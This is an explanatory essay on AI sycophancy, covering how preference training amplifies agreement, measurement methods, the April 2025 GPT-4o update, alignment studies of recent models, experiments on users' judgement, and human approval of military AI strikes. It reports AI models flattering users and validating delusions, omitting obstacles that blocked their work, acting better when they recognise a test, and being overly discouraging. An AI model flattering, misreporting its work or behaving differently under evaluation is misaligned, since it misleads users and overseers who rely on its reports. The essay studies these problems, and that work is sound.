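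1. Raters read a question with two answers, A and B, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
3. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a logistic function. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

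1 / (1 + *e*^−(*score of A* − *score of B*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. In this step, the reward model learns only how often people chose similar answers, not whether an answer is true.

A chatbot that pursued the score without limit might end up writing odd text that happened to score well, so developers also penalise it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*β* × *score*) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number *β* stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical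 name for the procedure above.)

### How a mild preference grows

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and the untrained model would agree with him 30% of the time and correct him 70%. A developer shows 100 raters one answer of each type. Ten of them know the facts and choose the correction. The other 90 cannot tell which answer is right, and two-thirds of them prefer the one that agrees with the user, so that answer wins by 60 votes to 40.

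To predict that result, the reward model has to score agreement about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Each unit of *β* then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At a *β* of 5, the trained model agrees with the mistaken user 76% of the time, more often than the raters chose agreement. The table shows how this rate depends on the raters and the strength of the training.

| Raters who prefer agreement | Model agrees at *β* = 1 | at *β* = 5 | at *β* = 10 |
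|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| 52% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

The top row shows what would have happened if 30 of the 100 raters had known the facts and the rest had behaved as before. The answer that agreed with the user would have narrowly lost, and the same training would have made the model more willing to correct people. Raters who can check an answer therefore matter a great deal, but there may be no raters who can check an answer about a quarrel between brothers.

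Shapira and colleagues proved more general versions of this result. Training has little effect if the original model almost never agrees with the false claim. With the 60–40 raters and a *β* of 5, a model that started at 1% would end at only 7%. They also showed that training can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the remaining 5% are so skilfully flattering that they score 2. Gentle training (*β* = 1) reduces agreement from 30% to 29%, but harder training (*β* = 3) gives much more weight to the rare high-scoring answers and raises agreement to 90%.

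A developer can produce the same effect without further training by having the model write several answers and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. In the 60–40 example, choosing from four answers would raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

### What raters have rewarded

Evidence that real raters like agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which analysed pairs of answers from a public set of preference data that Anthropic had collected. The study described each pair by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong. A year earlier, Perez and colleagues had found that larger models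 tended to be more sycophantic, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

Later work has narrowed this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of validation often came where agreement was appropriate. The study also cites work by Cheng and colleagues on four datasets, in which preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

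A slight preference can still matter, as the 52% row of the table shows. But if raters mostly reward agreement with people who are right, the reward model need not encourage flattery as long as it can tell who is right. If it can't, it may learn to reward agreement in general.

### The forms of sycophancy and how researchers measure them

The easiest form of sycophancy to measure is giving up a correct answer when challenged. A tester asks questions with known answers, objects to each correct reply, and counts how often the model changes its answer. Sharma and colleagues found that models changed their answers when users disagreed.

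A model should not ignore every objection, though, because the user may know something. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives A a 90% probability, but a user who is right about such matters 70% of the time insists on B. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the model's confidence in A should fall to 79%, so it should still answer A. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Atwell and colleagues that used a standard of this type and found that models move too far towards the user's belief. It also cites research by Wang and colleagues, who found that the user's view overrode facts the model had learned, and that this happened late in the model's processing. More factual training might not help in such cases.

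A tester can measure praise for poor work by submitting the same weak short story several times and changing only the accompanying message. In one version, the user says he wrote the story and is about to send it to a publisher; in another, he says he found it online. If the praise grows with the user's stake in the story, the model is flattering him. The tester does not need to establish how good the story is, but this method would miss a model that praised everyone's stories too much. Detecting that requires independent ratings of the work.

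Cheng and colleagues used forum votes to measure endorsement of the user's conduct, while other researchers did so by giving models both sides of the same conflict. Anthropic instead studied real conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

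These figures are not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found among writers already judged to be in the wrong, since many people who consult Claude about a relationship are presumably in the right. A classifier that reads only one side of the story can detect that Claude never asked about the absent brother, but not that he had the better case.

A chatbot feeds a delusion when it builds on a user's belief that is detached from reality, for instance by helping them decode supposed secret messages in number plates. This often develops over a long conversation, so a single question is a poor test. Developers instead have one model play the user for many turns while another judges the replies. A simulated user does not deteriorate as a person in crisis might, so a good score is less reassuring here than for any other form of sycophancy.

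### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of preference training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user testing it pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

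On the Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model received before each conversation. On the Monday, it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI says it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They concerned memory, fresher data and user feedback, and one added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs data probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Users who press the buttons are rating answers about themselves, while paid raters usually judge answers to strangers. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have shown how much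 each one contributed.

The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

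The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers. The new reward had trained the model to achieve the same thing, so a more flattering model would do better on both. The testers relied on judgement and came closer to the truth than the measurements did. This episode shows the danger of checking a model against the same signal that trained it, though it does not establish that testers' hunches are generally reliable.

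In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

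### Levels in current models

Sycophancy appears to have fallen since then. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, on the benchmark site Wizwand, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 4 for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. In early live tests, according to Wizwand, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, GPT-4o was easy to improve on, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

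Less is public about its successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, but none has a section headed "sycophancy". The closest material is simulated mental-health conversations and tests of whether the model deceives users about its work. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its newest models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A model that leaves out bad news also tells users what they want to hear, even when they have expressed no opinion for it to echo.

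For its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another model set up scenarios and played the users. A judging model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". The new model was less sycophantic than its predecessors. It was also less warm than Mythos 5, the model before it, and more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, because it more often followed a developer's instructions to assert something false if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless.

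Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and useful mainly for comparing models. It compared only its own models, so the scores do not show whether Claude flatters people more or less than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 does. The company also lists gaps in the testing, including very long conversations and languages other than English.

A model may also behave better because it has recognised the test. Anthropic looks for this by examining the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% of those for Mythos 5.2, the version released in November. Its criticism is that Anthropic does not report the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable,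 because a model that flatters less when it detects a test would look better in the audit than it is in use. Anthropic's study of real conversations largely avoids this problem, so studies of that type deserve more weight than simulated ones, despite the classifier's limits.

### Technical remedies

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a user's false belief, just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. In the 60–40 example, the penalty would be 0.41 points and the model would still agree 30% of the time. The penalty does not remove the original model's sycophancy. It also requires detecting when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

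Other researchers train models on artificial examples in which the correct answer does not depend on the user's opinion. Changing a model's standing instructions is quicker than retraining it. OpenAI changed them that Sunday but still withdrew the model the next day.

AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve the models' results on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving their general ability. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

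Agents that optimise a benchmark might learn to satisfy it without fixing the underlying fault, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing the improvements on a benchmark the agents had not worked with, in conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. This is good evidence that the agents can reduce faults people already know how to measure, such as abandoning correct answers, but people may not yet know how to measure whether a model takes the wrong side in a family quarrel.

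### When agreement is right

Some agreement that looks like flattery is good advice. If a woman asks for help planning a move from a well-paid job to a pottery studio, a chatbot that keeps raising, unasked, whether money matters more than pottery is a nuisance. Someone whose father died last week may need comfort more than a correction about the date of the funeral notice. OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that even desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects, and that no single default suits everyone. Anthropic had a similar difficulty before Fable 5.1. Its report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes a marked improvement in sycophancy, but with a caveat about discouraging replies.

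These results do not show that a chatbot has to be cold to be honest. Anthropic's definition of warmth includes keeping a positive attitude towards a user while disagreeing with them. A chatbot that contradicted everyone could get a perfect score on a test that measured only sycophancy, so developers should also test with users who are right, and count it as an error when the model fails to agree with them.

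People have authority over their own aims and tastes, and over which risks to their own interests they accept, but not over whether a studio is likely to make money, whether their pots are any good, or what they owe to somebody else. Accommodating a user becomes sycophancy when the user's wish for a particular answer changes what the model presents as true, good or fair. The chatbot can reasonably recommend the studio if the woman cares little about money, but her hope that it will make money should not raise the chatbot's estimate of her income.

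The line is harder to draw when the user's values are in dispute. Suppose the two brothers fell out over the care of their mother. One thinks whoever lives nearest should do the most, and the other thinks they should share the work equally. A chatbot that defers to each man's values will side with whichever one is typing. This may explain some of the cases in which models told both parties to a conflict that they were not wrong. The chatbot could truthfully tell each brother that he had acted on his own principle. But it would be sycophantic to tell each of them simply that he was right, because they were quarrelling about which principle was fair.

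## What agreeable answers do to the user's own judgement

A man who asks a chatbot whether he wronged his brother may get a true answer. Some philosophers think something would still be amiss if he believed it only because the chatbot said so. If they are right, making chatbots more honest would solve only part of the problem.

### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Most people will take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but it seems odder to take a stranger's word that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations for the difference: there may be no moral knowledge, one person may be unable to pass it to another, or relying on others may damage our character. Hills holds that we should aim for *moral understanding*, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to recognise similar cases. If the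 man merely learns that he should have done more for his mother, he knows what to think about this quarrel but may be no better at judging the next one.

Kenneth Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this idea with Kant's view that we should act because of our duty, not merely in accordance with it. Someone who apologises only because an adviser told him to does the right thing without seeing why it is right. Purves and colleagues make a similar complaint about a soldier who shoots only lawful targets but doesn't care about the reasons.

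*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, grants that being told a moral truth gives us knowledge at best, not understanding. But it argues that this makes relying on others less than ideal, not bad, and that we would not necessarily understand more if we ignored reliable advice. Jones and Schroeter (2014) go further, holding that people can learn moral reasons from others and then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that people can learn moral reasons this way, but not that they can then act for them. Jones and Schroeter also point out that people often have to decide together what to do, and that someone who trusts himself too much to defer at all can wreck the discussion.

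The critics seem right that a man who has just fallen out with his brother is a poor judge of his own case, and he may do better to take a sensible aunt's word now and understand her reasons later. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes how some people extend this reasoning to machines. They argue that insurers and forecasters do better with records of similar cases than with hunches, so an impartial AI might offer a moral "outside view". But an outside view helps the man only if it doesn't depend on what he hopes to hear.

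### Whether flattery is delegation

When a man asks a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel, it repeats his own verdict, so he has delegated only the checking of it. In effect, he has let the chatbot decide whether he needs to think about the quarrel any more. He is like an accountant who delegates an audit to someone who signs the books without reading them, so nobody checks them.

There is some evidence that flattery does close the question. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked about a conversation they might have with a friend, partner or relative about the same thing. Those who had used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. They also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.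 (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.)

People are also more willing to have a machine check moral conduct than make moral decisions. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found an average preference for AI of 46.9 for checking compliance with moral standards and 34.5 for making the moral decision. Participants who favoured AI for checking often said that it had no ulterior motives. However, training has biased a sycophantic chatbot's checks towards answers that please the user, even though the chatbot has no motives in the human sense.

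In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills also considers whether someone who trusts moral advice can shift the blame for a mistake to the adviser. The man with the sycophantic chatbot would have a weak case for doing so, because he had already made the mistake when the chatbot agreed with him.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

If 100 men are each 60% sure they were right, and their confidence is well judged, then 60 of them were right. An honest adviser who is correct 80% of the time would tell 48 of those 60 that they were right, and would mistakenly tell 8 of the other 40 the same. Of the 56 men who hear that they were right, 48 were, so each of the 56 can now be 86% sure.

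If the men consult a chatbot that always agrees, all 100 hear that they were right, though only 60 were. Its agreement therefore gives them no reason to change their confidence. But a man who takes the chatbot for an honest adviser will raise his confidence to 86%.

Most chatbots fall between the two. The middle row of the table shows a chatbot that clears 51% of the people who were in the wrong, the rate at which models did so in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. It also clears everyone who was in the right, which is a generous assumption.

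| Adviser | Clears those in the right | Clears those in the wrong | Justified confidence if it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
| Clears about half of those in the wrong | 100% | 51% | 75% | 0% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% | never happens |

The honest adviser would disagree with 44 of the 100 men, and the confidence of those 44 should then fall to 27%. Users of the chatbot that always agrees lose this chance to be corrected. Users of the chatbot in the middle row still learn something from its agreement, and should take any disagreement very seriously.

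Repetition makes the error worse. If the man treats the chatbot as an honest adviser, each agreement multiplies his odds of being right by four, from 3:2 to 6:1, then 24:1, then 96:1. After three consultations he is 99% sure. That would be justified if three independent advisers had agreed, but asking one chatbot three times is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to check a story.

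Suspecting a chatbot of flattery only partly protects a user's judgement. A user who thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or to agree with everyone should be 69% confident that he is right after it agrees with him once. He should still be 69% confident after it agrees three times, because repeated agreement also makes it more likely that the chatbot agrees with everyone. If it does, 69% is still too high.

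*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations with an imaginary user who updates perfectly by Bayes' theorem. This user could still become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. This happened even when the chatbot could not state anything false and the user knew it might be sycophantic. A chatbot can mislead a user without lying by mentioning only the facts that support the user's view. The simulation shows that even a rational user can fall into such a spiral, but it does not measure how often real people do.

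### Experiments on confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, tested a similar prediction on people. The 557 participants had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed without learning anything, whereas 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong.

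Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, while the group's average confidence in its guesses rose by 5 points. Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using one that Batista and Griffiths had instructed to confirm every guess. People did no worse with a chatbot that was told to make them feel intelligent but not which examples to choose, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

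The experiment shows that people can become more confident without getting closer to the truth, because the chatbot gives them evidence that fits their guess. It doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone, since nobody played without a chatbot. The game also took about five minutes, and the players had nothing at stake.

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels instead. The version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments, one more than the earlier version, and 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference that approval made, on seven-point scales.

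| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received an approving one. A warm tone made no difference to either outcome. People trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

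Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair", so people can mistake flattery for honest advice. But they can detect heavy flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, by 2.32 standard deviations.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so their results do not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. This may help explain why Ibrahim and colleagues, who used a neutral chatbot as the comparison, found no increase in blame for the other person. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

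### Adopting errors and delegating dishonesty

A chatbot can also mislead people who have no stake in the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to ChatGPT could consult it whenever they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

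In the first of three experiments, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback led people to reject wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%.

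Defense One described this as "cognitive surrender" and said that people followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. That goes further than Shaw and Nave's results, since participants' higher confidence suggests that most did not know. "Surrender" is also a harsh word for trusting ChatGPT on a short puzzle, which it would normally get right, and the researchers accept that such deference can be sensible. But the wrong answers were the ones many people would have thought of first, so the chatbot was in effect endorsing their hunch, which may have removed their reason to think again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

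People appear to want reasons on moral questions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's recommendations had relatively little influence on moral judgements when given without reasoning, but about as much as social pressure from other people when given with it. The participants seem to have worked the AI's arguments into their own thinking. On Hills's view, that should be better than simply deferring to the AI if the arguments are sound, but a sycophantic chatbot can produce a fluent argument for whichever side the user is on.

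*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on people who hand over a task and not just a question. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and could earn more by lying, because higher numbers paid more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had to instruct a machine to do the reporting, about 75% were honest if they wrote explicit rules for it, but no more than about 16% were if they only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Requests to cheat also rose when participants could choose the machine's training data instead of telling it what to do.

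In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, a vague instruction let people profit from a lie without having to state it. When language models and human agents received written instructions, the models were far more likely to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The experiments show that a compliant machine makes it easier to avoid asking whether an act is wrong, a question a human assistant might have raised by refusing. They do not show that delegation made anyone worse at telling right from wrong.

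### Studies in which flattery changed little

Two large studies from the second half of 2026 measured decisions and found much less harm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without first chatting with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chat than without it. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had predicted that the AI would push these participants further apart.

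A chatbot instructed to flatter more narrowed the gap between the views of opposite-leaning participants less than the ordinary version did, but it did not widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, allow for it and still pick up useful information, much as the middle row of the table of advisers suggests. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The chat narrowed the gap less among people who used AI less often, perhaps because they had not learned to discount the flattery.

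Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some decision-makers first talked to GPT-5.5, some to another participant and some to nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers. The AI endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. People found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

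The sample was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds, and only 64% of the participants who talked to a person believed they were talking to one. When Maier and colleagues asked the model outside any conversation how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. The model had adjusted its advice to suit the person it was talking to, but that person would probably have given a similar amount anyway.

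Neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so the findings can all be true. The man asking about his brother wants to know whether he behaved badly, so he has more reason to welcome a flattering answer than someone deciding how to invest, who wants to know what will happen. Flattery may affect how people see their past actions more than it affects what they choose next. But the studies also differ in what they compared, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, while the other two measured what people did.

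### Chatbots that question, and friends who flatter

A chatbot can improve a user's judgement by disagreeing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to tell a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the chatbot argued against that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is strong evidence that relying on a chatbot need not make people think worse.

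Chatbots can also use this persuasive ability to change users' moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to push their judgements in a set direction. Their views shifted towards stricter or more lenient standards without their noticing the intent, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Their judgements about punishment did not change. An effect that grows after such short conversations needs confirmation in a larger study.

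Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed a "Socratic assistant", a chatbot that would ask people for their reasons, point out inconsistencies and supply facts, but leave the verdict to them. It could ask the man what his brother would say had happened, and whether he would accept the same excuse from his brother. This would largely avoid Hills's objection, because the man would have to find the reasons himself. Boyd's argument also gives the proposal some support. He distinguishes testimony to which the listener merely defers from cooperative testimony, which he thinks can produce moral understanding.

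A Socratic assistant could still be sycophantic in its choice of questions, for example by asking the man how long he has felt unappreciated instead of what he said to his brother on the phone. Users may also find Socratic questioning tiresome, since most of the people to whom Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice preferred the sycophantic chatbot. But in their three-week trial, people who talked to a chatbot that challenged them ended up with much the same emotional well-being as those who talked to a sycophantic one, so honest questioning need not leave people unhappy.

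Friends flatter too, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Maier and colleagues argue that Cheng and colleagues made people look too frank by relying mainly on Reddit, where users are expected to argue. In Maier and colleagues' own study, hardly any human adviser openly challenged the other person's plan, but the AI still endorsed plans far more often than the human advisers did. Those advisers were strangers with no friendship to protect.

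In the updating example, three friends would each have a different history with the man, and one might know his brother. If all three take his side, their agreement is stronger evidence that he is right than three replies from one model, even if each friend is a little too kind. Unlike a chatbot, friends also get tired of the subject.

### Weeks of use and serious harm

In the longest experiment on flattery itself, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their intellectual humility did not change. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though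 they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and came from an exploratory measure, so it needs confirmation, but even a small effect could matter if it persisted among hundreds of millions of users.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that found no significant effect of the type of chatbot use people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The clearest evidence for the worry that people lose skills they stop practising comes from schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained, whereas calculators had saved time without that loss.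 Nobody has shown the same for moral judgement, which people may exercise in many other places.

The most serious reported harms involve delusions and suicide, and the evidence for them is mainly individual cases. In August 2025 the New York Times analysed the full transcript of a Canadian recruiter's conversations with ChatGPT, which lasted about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. He began to doubt it after he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote and how he responded, but a single case can't show how common such episodes are or whether he would have become deluded without the chatbot.

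Claims in lawsuits have a different standing because a complaint presents only one side's account. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. An earlier lawsuit made a similar allegation against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote to someone in distress, but it is much harder to prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

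Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophantic AI "has been shown" to make some users more likely to harm themselves, but they cite a newspaper report about a single teenager. The experiments cannot supply the missing evidence, because they recruited from the general population and nobody could ethically assign a suicidal person to a flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people of many backgrounds and personalities, which is a reason to doubt that only vulnerable people are susceptible, but does not show that the harm is equally serious for everyone.

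## The case for human approval and the evidence on whether it works

Most defenders of military AI argue that machines may search, sort and recommend, as long as a person with enough time, information and authority makes the decision. They rely on the fact that an officer can reject any proposed target, just as someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel can ignore the answer.

The officer needs time to examine the target, information beyond the machine's summary of it, and the authority to stop the strike if he spots a mistake. If he has all three, human approval has an advantage over either a machine or a person alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Software does not tire, and may find a rocket launcher that analysts missed in hours of video. An officer who knows that a village holds its market on Thursdays may reject a target that the software scored at 95%. The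 officer can also answer for the attack afterwards, so the defence of human approval addresses the claim about authority as well as the claim about competence.

### Two versions of the defence

Albert (2026), a Catholic who has studied security for two decades, replies to Leo XIV's encyclical in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*. He agrees that nobody may leave a lethal decision to a machine, but disagrees that armed forces should therefore stop developing military AI. Software could detect that civilians have gathered around a target since an officer chose it, or make a smaller and more precise strike possible. He argues that if democracies abstain while less scrupulous states and armed groups do not, the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect will be at greater risk.

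Albert concedes that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces harm to civilians, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support the pope's warning. He also writes that oversight means little if people approve strikes mechanically under time pressure, and that an officer at the end of the process would find it extremely hard to detect an error made near the start. He therefore wants five enforceable safeguards: meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review and democratic oversight. Under his proposal, Congress would fund only programmes that the Pentagon could show met these requirements. He worries about revised American targeting doctrine because it envisages systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, whereas previously a person initiated it.

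In the DKI APCSS chapter on the responsibilities of command, Lukas Filler places the human decision earlier. He thinks that stopping a weapon in mid-flight is often unrealistic, and that commanders exercise control mainly by testing a system, limiting what it may do and deciding whether to activate it. He compares the commander to the captain of a warship. If her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep, the navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Likewise, a commander who lets a machine carry out an attack remains responsible for the attack.

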